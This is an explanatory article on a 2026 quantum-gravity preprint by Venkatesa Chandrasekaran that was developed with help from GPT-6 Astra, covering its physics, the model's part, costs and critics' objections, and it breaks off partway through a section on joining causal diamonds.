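# The November 2026 quantum gravity preprint made with GPT-6 Astra

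## What does the preprint claim, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) is a physics preprint, a paper released before peer review, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity for empty four-dimensional spacetime. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, works at Stanford's Leinweber Institute for Theoretical Physics and, as Hamza Faisal reported in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (2026), on OpenAI's reasoning team. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped with several of the calculations and proofs. The preprint is dated 23 November 2026 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 25 November, with 83 pages and 34 figures. A later version is longer and numbers its sections differently, so the most disputed proof moved from Section 5.2, where critics first read it, to Section 5.3.

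Physicists have looked for a quantum theory of gravity for about a century. Chandrasekaran's route begins with a region of spacetime whose boundary consists of light rays. On that boundary the equations of gravity can be solved, and the solution leaves a set of data that one may choose freely. Chandrasekaran turns these data into quantum operators without first picking a spacetime for them to live in. According to the abstract of the later version, four main results follow:

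- Overlaps between quantum states of the gravitational field stay finite when the calculation includes arbitrarily short wavelengths, although the usual approximation can give an infinite answer for the same quantity.
- A large region of this kind, with an upper limit on its size, has only finitely many perfectly distinguishable quantum states.
- The entropy of a black hole comes out at its accepted value. For large black holes without spin or charge, so does the next and much smaller term, with the coefficient that the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by a different method.
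- Einstein's equations return at low energies, together with their first quantum correction.

Any of these would be a notable result, and critics dispute all of them to some degree. Jonathan Oppenheim, in his essay *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), and Christopher Mogni, in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026), both raise serious objections to the proof that the number of states is finite, on which the entropy result depends.

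### Gravity without matter

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Its basic quantity is the metric, a rule that gives the distance or elapsed time between any two neighbouring events. Planets and light rays follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime, and the shape of those paths looks like the pull of the Sun. Einstein's equations relate the curvature at each place to the energy and momentum of the matter there.

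Where there is no matter, the equations reduce to R_ab = Λg_ab. Here g_ab is the metric, Λ is the cosmological constant (which may be zero), and R_ab is the Ricci tensor, the part of the curvature that makes a small ball of freely falling dust begin to shrink or swell. The equations leave the rest of the curvature free. This part changes the ball's shape but not its volume, and it can travel through space as a gravitational wave with two independent patterns of stretching and squeezing, called polarizations.

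In descriptions of the proposal, "empty" means only that the theory has no matter, which here includes light as well as electrons and atoms. The theory still has gravitational waves, and it has black holes because the geometry of an isolated black hole solves the matter-free equations. The preprint's "light rays" are purely geometric paths that light would follow if there were any.

Much of the difficulty in quantizing general relativity comes from another of its features, which is that coordinates have no physical meaning. Two descriptions that differ only in how they label the points of spacetime describe the same world, a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance. In other quantum theories, a field sits on a fixed spacetime, and one can say where and when a measurement happens before knowing anything about the field. In gravity, spacetime itself fluctuates. Chandrasekaran wants a theory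 that is background independent, meaning that it singles out no spacetime in advance.

### Quantum states and their number

The possible states of a quantum system together form its Hilbert space. The dimension of this space is the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. An electron's spin has dimension two, because a measurement along any axis gives either up or down. Ten such spins have dimension 2^10, or 1,024. Even a single mass on a spring has infinite dimension, because it has infinitely many energy levels.

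A field behaves like a collection of such springs, one for every wavelength that fits into the region, and there is no shortest wavelength. By this count, the gravitational field inside a thimble has infinitely many distinguishable states. The claim that the number is finite is strong because it means that nearly all the states we would count in an ordinary field theory are not independent states of the region.

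The argument also repeatedly uses overlaps and traces. The overlap of two states is a number whose squared size gives the probability of finding a system in one state when it was prepared in the other. It is zero for perfectly distinguishable states. A theory with infinite overlaps gives no probabilities. When nobody knows the exact state of a system, physicists describe it with a density matrix, an array whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of the various states. The sum of those entries is called the trace, and it must equal one. If the sum does not exist, there is no density matrix from which to calculate entropy.

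This is an obstacle for bounded regions. Mogni recalls that in quantum field theory on a fixed spacetime, the observables of a region generally form a type III algebra, which has no trace. Approximate treatments that include some of gravity's response can give a type II algebra, which has a trace but still has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Chandrasekaran claims to reach a type I algebra, the kind in quantum mechanics textbooks, and then to show that the dimension is also finite for a region of limited size. The entropy of a system with N equally likely states is the natural logarithm of N, so a finite N sets an upper limit on the entropy.

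### Why expanding in Newton's constant fails

The standard method for making a quantum theory out of a field works very well for electromagnetism. To apply it to gravity, physicists choose a background spacetime, usually a flat one, and treat the gravitational field as small ripples on it, whose quanta are called gravitons. They then compute each process as a series in powers of Newton's constant G, which sets the strength of gravity. When two gravitons scatter, the leading term includes the exchange of a third. Later terms contain loops, in which intermediate gravitons of every possible wavelength contribute to a sum. The short wavelengths make this sum infinite, a problem called an ultraviolet divergence after the short-wavelength end of the spectrum of light.

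A theory with infinite sums can still make predictions. In the quantum theory of electrons and light, physicists absorb the infinities into a few measured quantities, chiefly the electron's mass and charge, and the theory then predicts everything else. This works because the strength of electromagnetism is a pure number, about 1/137. G has units, and it forms a pure number only in the combination GE²/(ħc⁵), where E is the energy of the process, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Each further power of G therefore brings two more powers of energy, which makes the sums over short wavelengths diverge more strongly. New kinds of infinity keep appearing, and each needs a new constant whose value only an experiment could supply.

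A theory with infinitely many adjustable constants predicts nothing at energies where all of them matter. Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti showed by explicit calculation in the 1980s that this problem first appears at two loops in gravity without matter. The expansion therefore fails as a complete theory, but at low energies the extra constants have almost no effect, so it remains a good approximation for anything anyone can now measure.

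Chandrasekaran first argues that infinities in quantum gravity can come from expanding in powers of G before integrating. A simple integral shows how this can happen. The integral of e^(−Gx) over all positive x is 1/G, which is finite for any positive G. But if e^(−Gx) is first expanded as 1 − Gx + G²x²/2 − …, the integral of every term is infinite. In gravity, gravitational waves slow the spreading of light rays, an effect known as focusing. In the preprint, this effect damps the contribution of short wavelengths as long as G keeps its actual value. One of the overlaps Chandrasekaran computes is finite at fixed G but diverges at two loops when expanded in G.

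However, the classic divergences appear in scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities for gravitons to collide and fly apart. An overlap of two states on a light cone is a different quantity. In the discussion that closes the later version, Chandrasekaran outlines how one might calculate the scattering of two gravitons, calls the explicit evaluation an important test, and leaves it to future work. A finite overlap is some evidence that the method can remove the divergences, but it does not yet show that the scattering amplitudes are finite.

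### Light cones, causal diamonds and corners

When a flashbulb in the middle of a large hall fires for an instant, its light spreads outward as a sphere, which has a radius of 3 metres after 10 nanoseconds. The whole history of that growing sphere is the future light cone of the flash. Diagrams leave out one dimension of space and show time running upward, so the growing sphere becomes a growing circle and its history a cone. If a spherical mirror of radius 3 metres is centred on the bulb, the light strikes it everywhere at once, turns back, and converges on the bulb 20 nanoseconds after the flash. The history of the shrinking sphere is part of the past light cone of this second event, the light's return to the bulb.

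The two cones enclose a causal diamond, which contains every event that a signal from the flash could reach in time for a reply to get back by the moment of return. The cones meet at the mirror 10 nanoseconds after the flash, in a sphere called the corner of the diamond. Its area, A, is about 113 square metres. The mirror is only an aid to picturing the diamond. Any two events define a causal diamond if a slower-than-light traveller could get from one to the other and they are close enough together for their light cones to stay regular.

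A gravitational wave crossing the hall pushes neighbouring rays together in one direction and pulls them apart in another, a distortion known as shear, so the corner may no longer be a round sphere. The rays thus carry a record of the gravitational waves that have crossed them. The preprint's drawing of a causal diamond differs from this one in a way that matters later: Chandrasekaran cuts off the two tips and closes the openings with small caps of space.

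### The entropy of a black hole

A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, and its boundary is the horizon. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system can only increase. But if someone throws a cup of hot tea into a black hole, the tea's entropy seems to vanish from the world, an example Edward Witten retells in lecture slides from 2021. In the early 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein, prompted by questions from his adviser John Wheeler, wanted to save the law by giving the black hole an entropy of its own. He needed a property of the hole that can only grow. Stephen Hawking had just proved that the area of the horizon never decreases, whereas a rotating hole can lose mass as it slows down.

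Bekenstein (1973), in *Black Holes and Entropy*, made the entropy proportional to this area and estimated the constant by considering the simplest case, a single elementary particle falling in. In units where G and c are 1, a particle of mass μ and radius b increases the horizon area by at least 8πμb. In quantum theory, the particle's radius cannot be smaller than about ħ/μ, so the mass cancels and the minimum increase is about 8πħ for any particle. An outside observer loses at least one bit of information, whether the particle still exists, and one bit corresponds to an entropy of ln 2. Dividing ln 2 by 8πħ gives the constant, so S = (ln 2/8π)A/ħ, or about 0.028 A/ħ. Bekenstein thought this was probably within a factor of two of the correct value, and added that finding the exact value would require an understanding of the quantum reality behind the black hole.

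Many physicists would not have it. An object that absorbs everything and emits nothing must have a temperature of zero, and, as LibreTexts' *Black Hole Thermodynamics* explains the objection, something at zero temperature cannot have a changing entropy. Bekenstein himself warned against taking the temperature in his formulas literally. In 1974 Hawking removed the difficulty by calculating how quantum fields behave near a horizon. He found that a black hole does radiate, like a hot body, at a temperature T = ħc³/(8πkGM), where M is its mass and k is Boltzmann's constant. Ordinary thermodynamics then fixes the entropy. Adding energy c²dM at temperature T raises the entropy by c²dM/T, and summing these steps from zero mass upward gives S = 4πkGM²/(ħc). Written in terms of the horizon area, this is the Bekenstein-Hawking formula:

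S = kc³A/(4Għ)

In units where c and k are 1 it becomes A/(4Għ). The constant is a quarter, about nine times Bekenstein's estimate.

Even an ordinary black hole has an enormous entropy. If it has the mass of the Sun, 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms, the radius of its horizon is 2GM/c², or about 2.95 kilometres. The horizon's area is 4π times the radius squared, or about 1.1 × 10⁸ square metres. The formula's natural unit of area is the Planck area, Għ/c³, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. Dividing the horizon's area by four times the Planck area gives an entropy of about 10⁷⁷, and *Black holes in the classical and quantum world* (2023) gives the same figure. In laboratory units this is 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin, according to Pinochet (2024) in *Hawking for everyone*. A crude estimate that treats the Sun as a gas of protons, with one unit of entropy for each, gives about 10⁵⁷, so a black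 hole of the same mass has about 10²⁰ times the Sun's entropy.

Since the nineteenth century, physicists have understood the entropy of a gas as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Bekenstein applied this interpretation to black holes, writing that entropy is "in a sense, a count of states". If so, a black hole of one solar mass has about e^(10⁷⁷) quantum states, a number with some 4 × 10⁷⁶ digits. In general relativity, a static black hole is distinguished only by its mass, so these states, if they exist, must be described by a quantum theory of gravity.

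The formula is also unusual for a count of states, because the entropy it gives grows with surface area, whereas the entropy of a gas grows with volume. Together with the covariant entropy bound, a conjectured general limit, it suggests that any bounded region of space has only finitely many independent states, and that their number depends on the area of the region's boundary. The diamond in the hall would have a maximum entropy of about 10⁷¹ if the limit were a quarter of its corner area in Planck units. Physicists expected this finiteness before the preprint, and Chandrasekaran offers a derivation of it from general relativity itself, without assuming a shortest length.

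No experiment has tested the formula. A black hole of one solar mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which Pinochet calls undetectable. Physicists still trust the formula because Hawking's calculation uses only quantum fields on a gently curved spacetime, where both parent theories should hold, and assumes nothing about what happens at the Planck length. A quantum theory of gravity that contains general relativity as its low-energy limit should therefore give the same factor of one quarter. Without data, this has become a standard test for new theories. It is the first of three checks that Oppenheim proposes for any new candidate. He adds that the theory should get the number by counting microscopic states, which he says the preprint does not do.

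### Other routes to quantum gravity

Chandrasekaran's introduction compares the new proposal with three of the older approaches to the same problem. String theory replaces particles that meet at a point with small strings that split and join, which removes the difficulty at short distances. At long wavelengths it reproduces general relativity. But its answers come as a series in the strength with which strings interact, and in Chandrasekaran's account this series does not determine the full theory, even for particles scattering in flat space. Loop quantum gravity quantizes the geometry of a slice of space, described by the slice's metric and the way it bends within spacetime. Researchers have not settled how to impose the equation that links one slice to the next so that results do not depend on the slicing and the theory recovers Einstein's equations on large scales.

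AdS/CFT is a correspondence between gravity in anti-de Sitter space, a spacetime with a negative cosmological constant, and a quantum theory without gravity on that spacetime's distant boundary. The boundary theory already defines the probabilities for processes inside, without an expansion in G. The correspondence also connects area to quantum information, since the area of certain surfaces in the interior measures how strongly parts of the boundary theory are entangled. Chandrasekaran wants something comparable for a finite region, using gravitational data on the region's own boundary in place of the distant boundary. The proposal's method is closest to that of loop quantum gravity. Oppenheim classes both as canonical quantization, in which physicists promote the variables of a classical theory to quantum operators and hope that a consistent theory results. The original version of that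 programme stalled in the 1980s, and he regards it as a reason for suspicion from the start. Chandrasekaran departs from it by solving the constraints of general relativity on light cones before quantizing.

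## What did GPT-6 Astra contribute?

The acknowledgements, just before Appendix A, describe the model's part in a single sentence. Chandrasekaran writes that several of the paper's calculations and proofs came out of a "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra. It lasted "many months" and used about 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI provided the computing power. Chandrasekaran does not name any of the calculations or proofs, and the sentence does not indicate whether the model suggested any of the ideas behind the theory, such as the decision to start from light cones.

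Chandrasekaran also thanks 15 physicists for discussions and comments on the draft, among them Juan Maldacena, Raphael Bousso and Andrew Strominger, and above all Wayne Weng. That they commented on the draft does not mean they endorse its results. Chandrasekaran thanks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who later promoted the paper online, Sebastien Bubeck, and "my OpenAI colleagues" for encouragement. The later version of the preprint adds three more physicists' names, a discussion section and an appendix. The sentence about GPT-6 Astra is unchanged, including the token count, so readers cannot tell whether the model helped with the additions.

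Chandrasekaran gives only a Stanford address on the title page, but the phrase "my OpenAI colleagues" confirms the second job at OpenAI. That job matters here because OpenAI also supplied the computing power and sells the model.

The "many months" are hard to reconcile with the model's release date. *OpenAI推出新模型GPT‑6 Astra API提价* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), gives that date as 3 September 2026, only 81 days before the date on the preprint. The most likely explanation is that Chandrasekaran, as an employee, had the model early. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so some people were evidently using it for research before the release. Chandrasekaran may also have counted work with earlier models as work with GPT-6 Astra.

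### The physicist's earlier work

Chandrasekaran was working on closely related problems years before GPT-6 Astra existed. Much of that work concerns algebras of observables, which consist of the quantities that one could measure in a region of spacetime and the rules for adding and multiplying them. Chandrasekaran, Geoff Penington and Edward Witten studied these algebras in two papers from 2023. *An algebra of observables for de Sitter space*, written with Roberto Longo, covers part of an expanding universe, and *Large N algebras and generalized entropy* covers the outside of a black hole. They included the energy of an observer among the observables in the first paper and the energy of the boundary in the second. This turns a type III algebra, which has no trace, into a type II algebra, which has one.

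Two papers with Éanna Flanagan are even closer to the new preprint. *Horizon phase spaces in general relativity* (2023) deals with the classical variables of gravity on surfaces made of light rays. *Subregion algebras in classical and quantum gravity* (January 2026) quantizes small ripples on part of a black hole's horizon, along with "edge modes", extra variables that record the position and orientation of the region's boundary.

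The preprint combines a boundary made of light rays, edge modes on that boundary, and an algebra that contains its own energy, all of which appeared in the earlier papers. Its new steps are to give up the fixed background spacetime and to argue that the number of states is finite. Since the last of the earlier papers appeared eight months before GPT-6 Astra's release, Chandrasekaran probably chose the direction and the basic tools, but this history cannot show who found a particular proof.

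At least one idea in the preprint came from outside the model's training. A section on regions of space that fall into two separate pieces uses a criterion that McNamara and Wang posted in July 2026, but OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. Either Chandrasekaran supplied the criterion, or the model found it with a search tool.

### What 400 million tokens amount to

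By the rule of thumb on OpenAI's help pages, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 400 million tokens is about 300 million words, or 3,000 novels of 100,000 words each. This is a rough figure because equations probably yield fewer words per token. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

Chandrasekaran cannot have read that much, and much of it was probably repetition. When someone asks a model a further question, the software normally resends the whole conversation, and the model processes all of it again. If a conversation already holds 200,000 tokens of drafts and derivations, another 2,000 questions would use 400 million tokens, even with short answers. Over 81 days, that is about 25 questions a day, which one person could easily ask. The total may also include reasoning that the model produces before it answers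 and that the user never sees. Chandrasekaran gives no breakdown of the total.

The cost depends heavily on that breakdown. The developer documentation lists prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $1 for input stored from an earlier request, and $50 for output. At these rates, 400 million tokens would cost $400 if all were stored input, $4,000 if all were new input, and $20,000 if all were output. A more realistic mixture might be 300 million stored, 60 million new, and 40 million output, which would cost $2,900. Very long prompts and faster service cost more. These are customer prices, and OpenAI gave Chandrasekaran the computing power.

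The token count measures how much text passed through the model. The collaboration was extensive, since polishing the English of an 83-page paper would take far fewer than 400 million tokens. But a model that spends a week on a mistaken approach uses more tokens than one that finds a proof at the first attempt. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's work ended up in the paper, and it can't show whether that work is correct.

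### Two papers with a clearer division of labour

The acknowledgements leave out details that would help readers judge the model's contribution: what Chandrasekaran asked, which steps the model supplied, how often it was wrong and how the errors were found. They also don't include a link to a transcript. OpenAI gave much more detail about two physics papers earlier in the year.

The first, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Its human authors are Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil, who signed on behalf of OpenAI. They studied collisions in which one gluon has negative helicity and all the others positive. Helicity is the orientation of a particle's spin relative to its direction of motion. At tree level, the simplest approximation,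 which leaves out all loops, a textbook argument gives a scattering amplitude of zero for such collisions, but it assumes that the particles' momenta have no special alignment. The authors found that the amplitude is not zero for an exceptional alignment they call half-collinear.

OpenAI's account gives the work in order:

1. The human authors calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions.
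2. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern in them and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal version of GPT-5.2, running with additional software, worked on the problem for about 12 hours. It arrived at the same formula and produced a proof.
4. The authors verified the formula with a standard recursion relation, which builds the amplitude for many gluons out of the amplitudes for fewer. They also checked that it behaves as it should when one gluon's energy becomes very small.

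The second paper extends the result to gravitons. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the same authors gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes in gravity. The model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a sum over a large family of branching diagrams with a single determinant, and wrote a first draft of the paper. OpenAI published a transcript of this first exchange. The authors spent much of the time between the two papers confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up the results.

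Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI and is an author of both papers, wrote both accounts for the company, so they are hardly neutral. Still, they specify which formula the model proposed and how people tested it, and for the graviton paper anyone can compare the account with the transcript. The results they describe are also far more modest than Chandrasekaran's, because they are at tree level, where the infinities that spoil quantum gravity do not arise.

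### Why a formula is easier to check than a theory

The gluon paper could be precise partly because its result was a closed formula, an explicit expression into which one can put numbers. A simpler example shows how to check such a result. The first odd number is 1, the first two add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. This suggests that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Anyone can test the guess on a few more cases. No matter who made the guess or how, one can prove it by showing that it is right for n = 1 and stays right when the next odd number, 2n + 1, is added, since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

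The gluon formula is far more complicated, but its authors could check it in much the same way. They could compare it with their own results for up to six gluons, and they then used the recursion relation to test it for larger numbers, for which they had no hand calculations.

Chandrasekaran's preprint solves the equations of gravity on light cones, chooses variables, fixes the order in which quantum operators multiply, builds a Hilbert space and sets a limit on the size of a causal diamond before counting states and calculating an entropy. Several of these steps are choices or definitions, which no one can test by putting in numbers, and a mistake in an early step can invalidate everything after it. Even if this construction has no mistakes, others may be possible. In the later version, Chandrasekaran accepts that two quantum theories could both avoid the infinities and have the same semiclassical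 limit, yet predict different probabilities for the same measurement.

The construction leads to results that can be compared with established physics, chiefly black hole entropy and Einstein's equations. This is weaker evidence than it looks because these answers were already known. In a long argument with many choices, an author can unintentionally favour those that give the expected answer, and so can a model with the same answers in its training data.

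One part of the preprint is closer to the gluon case. Chandrasekaran gives a finite closed formula for the amplitude of a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing on a light cone. Other physicists can check the formula independently, for instance by evaluating the original integral numerically. Agreement would confirm the calculation, but not that the integral correctly describes gravity.

GPT-6 Astra could very likely handle calculations of this kind. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. The benchmark does not test the ability to choose the right definitions for a new physical theory.

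### Who gets the credit

Some of the press gave the model much more credit than its user did. The headline of the Spanish outlet Qué!'s *Un paper dice que GPT-6 Astra unificó gravedad y cuántica* (2026) translates as "A paper says that GPT-6 Astra unified gravity and quantum theory". Chandrasekaran makes no such claim. On the Chinese portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026) described the model as making a run at a grand unified theory. That is also wrong about the physics, because such a theory would join different forces of nature, and the preprint deals only with gravity. The article first describes the core derivations of the whole study as joint work with the model, but further down it limits the joint work to several derivations and proofs, as the acknowledgements do.

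Oppenheim calls the preprint a "single-author paper written with GPT-6 Astra", but elsewhere in the same essay describes it as the work of Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra, as if the two were co-authors. The first description fits the evidence better. Chandrasekaran is the only author, and so is responsible for every proof in the paper, including any that the model drafted, and has to repair or withdraw the disputed proof if it fails.

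The Polish magazine iMagazine got the balance about right in *Nie, fizycy nie ogłosili właśnie teorii wszystkiego* (2026). The article opens by denying that physicists have just announced a theory of everything, and it credits the method to a Stanford physicist whom GPT-6 Astra helped with proofs for months.

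## Why start from light cones, and what is the gravitational clock?

To predict how a gravitational field will develop, one has to know its starting state, and general relativity does not permit every starting state. Some of Einstein's equations, called constraints, relate parts of the starting data to one another. Electromagnetism has a simple example. One cannot freely choose the electric field at every point at a given instant, because its field lines can begin and end only on electric charges.

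On an ordinary slice of space, the starting data for gravity are the metric of the slice and how the slice bends within spacetime. At each point, these data must satisfy four equations, which are nonlinear in the data and involve rates of change in all three directions of space. Changing the geometry in one place requires compensating changes elsewhere on the slice. A computer can solve the equations for one pair of colliding black holes at a time, but Chandrasekaran's method needs variables that can be chosen independently and that together label every solution. Nobody has an explicit formula for such variables on an ordinary slice.

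Wieland (2024), in *Quantum geometry of the null cone*, explains why light cones are easier. If you push the middle of a slice of space towards the future while keeping its edge fixed, the new slice describes the same physical state. When you push it as far as it will go, it becomes a surface made of light rays, which can represent all the slices with that edge. There is little freedom left in how to describe this surface. You can still relabel the points along each ray, but points on different rays cannot affect each other. The constraints become ordinary differential equations, in which the unknown quantity changes only along the ray. Solving one is like working out a car's speed from its starting speed and its acceleration at every later moment.

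### The Raychaudhuri equation and focusing

The most important of these constraints is the Raychaudhuri equation, which governs the size of a thin bundle of neighbouring rays. Let u be the affine parameter, which plays the role of distance along a ray and is unique up to a starting point and a unit. The expansion Θ is the fractional rate at which the bundle's cross-sectional area grows with u. The shear σ is the rate at which the cross-section changes shape, and σ² is the sum of the squares of its components. In spacetime without matter,

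dΘ/du = −½Θ² − σ².

The first term on the right is present even in flat spacetime, where light from a flash spreads over an area proportional to u². There Θ = 2/u, and the first term alone accounts for its decline. The second term comes from the shear caused by gravitational waves. It is never positive, so shear slows the bundle's growth whichever way it stretches the cross-section. Matter would add a third term. A cosmological constant adds nothing, because it enters Einstein's equations multiplied by the metric, and the metric assigns zero length to a light ray.

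The equation becomes simpler in terms of a local radius ρ, defined for each ray so that the bundle's area is ρ² times the solid angle it fills. Then Θ is (2/ρ)dρ/du, and the Raychaudhuri equation reads

d²ρ/du² = −½σ²ρ.

Without shear the right-hand side is zero and ρ grows at a steady rate. With shear, the rate falls.

Chandrasekaran now measures progress along the ray by area instead of by u. Let v = ρ/ρ_S, where ρ_S is the local radius ρ at the point where the ray reaches the corner. Then v is 1 at the corner and has a fixed value ε, between 0 and 1, at the edge of the small cap that replaces the tip of the cone. With ε = 0.1, the edge of the cap has one hundredth of the corner's area.

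Write p for the growth rate dρ/du, and s for the rate at which the cross-section changes shape per unit of v. Since dv/du = p/ρ_S, the shear σ equals sp/ρ_S. Substituting this into the equation for ρ and dividing by p gives

d(ln p)/dv = −½vs².

The growth rate has disappeared from the right-hand side, which now contains only v and the changing shape of the bundle. One can therefore choose the shape at every v and find the growth rate with a single integral:

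p(v) = p_ε e^(−Ξ(v)), where Ξ(v) = ½ ∫ w s(w)² dw, taken from w = ε to w = v.

Here p_ε is the growth rate at the edge of the cap, and Ξ is the focusing, which starts at zero and can only rise because it adds up squares. These are equations (3.26b) and (3.26c) in the later version of the preprint, and Mogni uses the same numbers for them. Mogni also spells out how the two polarizations of gravitational waves enter. If the fields z¹ and z² describe the shape of the cross-section, then s² is half of (dz¹/dv)² + e^(2z¹)(dz²/dv)². None of this uses a weak-wave approximation.

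Short waves focus the bundle much more strongly than long ones of the same amplitude, because s is a rate of change. Suppose z¹ oscillates with an amplitude of 0.1 and a wavelength of 0.1 in v, from v = 0.1 to the corner, while z² stays at zero. Ξ then reaches about 2.4, and the bundle is growing about 11.5 times more slowly at the corner than it would without the wave. Halving the wavelength quadruples Ξ and raises the slowdown factor to more than 17,000. This is the classical effect behind the preprint's claim that gravity damps the contribution of short wavelengths.

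### Reading the clock

The affine parameter that elapses between the cap and the corner follows from the growth rate. To cross a small interval dv, the bundle needs du = ρ_S dv/p. Adding up these steps gives an elapsed parameter that still depends on the arbitrary unit for u. If someone doubles the number of units, however, the growth rate per unit at the cap, p_ε, falls by half. The product of the two does not change, and Chandrasekaran uses it as the reading of the gravitational clock for that ray:

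u* = ρ_S ∫ e^(Ξ(v)) dv, taken from v = ε to v = 1.

With ε = 0.1, if no gravitational wave crosses the ray, Ξ stays at zero, e^Ξ stays at 1, and the reading is 0.9 ρ_S. If a short burst of shear at v = 0.5 instead raises Ξ from zero to ln 2, e^Ξ jumps from 1 to 2. The stretch before the burst still contributes 0.4 ρ_S, but the stretch after it contributes 2 × 0.5 ρ_S, so the reading is 1.4 ρ_S. For the diamond in the hall, whose corner has a radius of 3 metres, the two readings are 2.7 and 4.2 metres, or 9 and 14 nanoseconds at the speed of light.

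The bundle takes longer to grow to a given area because its rays no longer spread apart as quickly. The light itself does not slow down. The delay also keeps building up after the wave has gone, so the timing of the burst matters. If the same rise in Ξ came at v = 0.9, the reading would be only 1.0 ρ_S.

If a burst of this strength lasted from v = 0.45 to v = 0.55 and stretched the bundle steadily in one direction, it would turn a circular cross-section into an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide. By contrast, the waves that reach detectors on Earth change lengths by roughly one part in 10²¹. For such waves the delay is negligible, and the clock simply measures the diamond's radius.

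Each ray has its own reading, and Chandrasekaran combines them into an average over the corner in which rays with a larger ρ_S count for more:

ū* = ∫ρ_S u* / ∫ρ_S,

where both integrals run over all directions. If the burst at v = 0.5 struck half the rays of a round corner and missed the others, the average would be 1.15 ρ_S. Every solution of Einstein's equations thus comes with a definite reading, and nobody has to bring in a clock from outside. An upper limit on it restricts both the size of the corner and the radiation on the cone, which is why Chandrasekaran caps the reading in order to count quantum states.

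The affine parameter is not the time on anyone's watch, because no time passes along a light ray. Before the preprint, Ciambelli, Freidel and Leigh had defined a closely related parameter along the rays, the "dressing time", which is constructed from the gravitational field itself. Chandrasekaran notes that the clock reading can be expressed in terms of it. Along each ray, the dressing time increases with u at a rate proportional to ρ.

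### What one can still choose

Solving the constraints leaves a set of independent variables and their momenta, called the reduced phase space. Most of these variables describe gravitational waves. On an ordinary slice, describing a wave requires both its height and its rate of change, which makes four functions for the two polarizations. On a light cone, two functions are enough, because the wave's profile along a ray already determines its rate of change along that ray.

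This economy complicates quantization. In classical mechanics, the Poisson bracket of two variables indicates whether they will commute as quantum operators, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. At two separate points on an ordinary slice, the brackets of the field variables vanish because neither point can influence the other. On a light ray, one point can influence another, and the bracket of the wave variables is not zero. The values of z¹ and z² along a ray are therefore unsuitable as independent quantum variables.

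In Appendix A.4 of the later version, Chandrasekaran gets around this with a change of variables. The method places the wave's profile along each of the two equal sides of a right-angled triangle, so that the two copies agree at the right angle, which represents the corner of the diamond. An equation similar to the one for a travelling wave then determines a field inside the triangle. Along the third side, the field's value and its slope across that side serve as a position and a momentum, independent at each point. The procedure can be reversed to recover the original profile. It requires ε to be greater than zero, because Chandrasekaran's limit on how steep the field can become grows as 1/ε². The mathematics therefore requires cutting off the tips, but a second diamond can cover whatever the cut removes.

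The remaining variables belong to the corner. One is the area assigned to each direction, which adds up to the total area A. Two more describe how to match the rays of one cone with those of the other, since each cone has its own angular labels.

These choices, with starting values at the corner, fix the rest of the geometry. First, the Raychaudhuri equation gives the area along each ray. Next, Damour's equation gives the twisting of the directions perpendicular to the cone's cross-sections. A third equation then gives the expansion in the other light-ray direction, which leads away from the cone, and a fourth gives the shear in that direction. Each step uses the results of the previous ones and requires only integration along the rays. The cosmological constant first appears explicitly in the third equation.

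### Edge modes and the boost

If a picture and its frame slide across a wall together, the visible part of the picture stays the same, but if only the frame moves, a different part shows. Similarly, for a region of spacetime, relabelling all points, including those on the boundary, changes nothing physical, but moving the boundary relative to the gravitational field inside does. This is why the edge modes, which record the boundary's position and orientation, count as separate variables.

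Chandrasekaran uses light cones to say where something happens without relying on a fixed background. An observable might be the shear at a given affine distance along a ray leaving the corner in a given direction, with the polarization measured against axes carried along from the corner. This description refers only to the boundary and the field, so it is meaningful in every spacetime that contains such a ray.

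One edge mode is especially important for the rest of the theory. At each point of the corner, two light-ray directions are perpendicular to it, one along each cone. A boost of rapidity η stretches the unit along one direction by e^η and shrinks the unit along the other by the same factor, without moving the corner or changing its area.

The area is the momentum that goes with this boost. In mechanics, a small change in the end point of a motion changes the action by the momentum times the change in position, so varying the action shows which momentum belongs to which variable. When the action of general relativity is varied in a region with a corner, the corner contributes its area divided by 8πG, times the change in rapidity. So A/(8πG) is related to the boost as angular momentum is to a rotation. In the quantum theory, a boost by η multiplies a state of definite area by the phase e^(iηA/(8πGħ)).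 Steven Carlip and Claudio Teitelboim found this pairing in work on black holes in the 1990s, and the preprint cites them for it.

Two regions that meet at a corner each have their own frame there. Boosting both frames by the same amount changes only the description of the spacetime, so the physical variable is the relative boost, which is the difference between the two rapidities.

### Joining diamonds

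A theory of one diamond would be of little use without a way to build larger regions, and Chandrasekaran joins diamonds in three ways.

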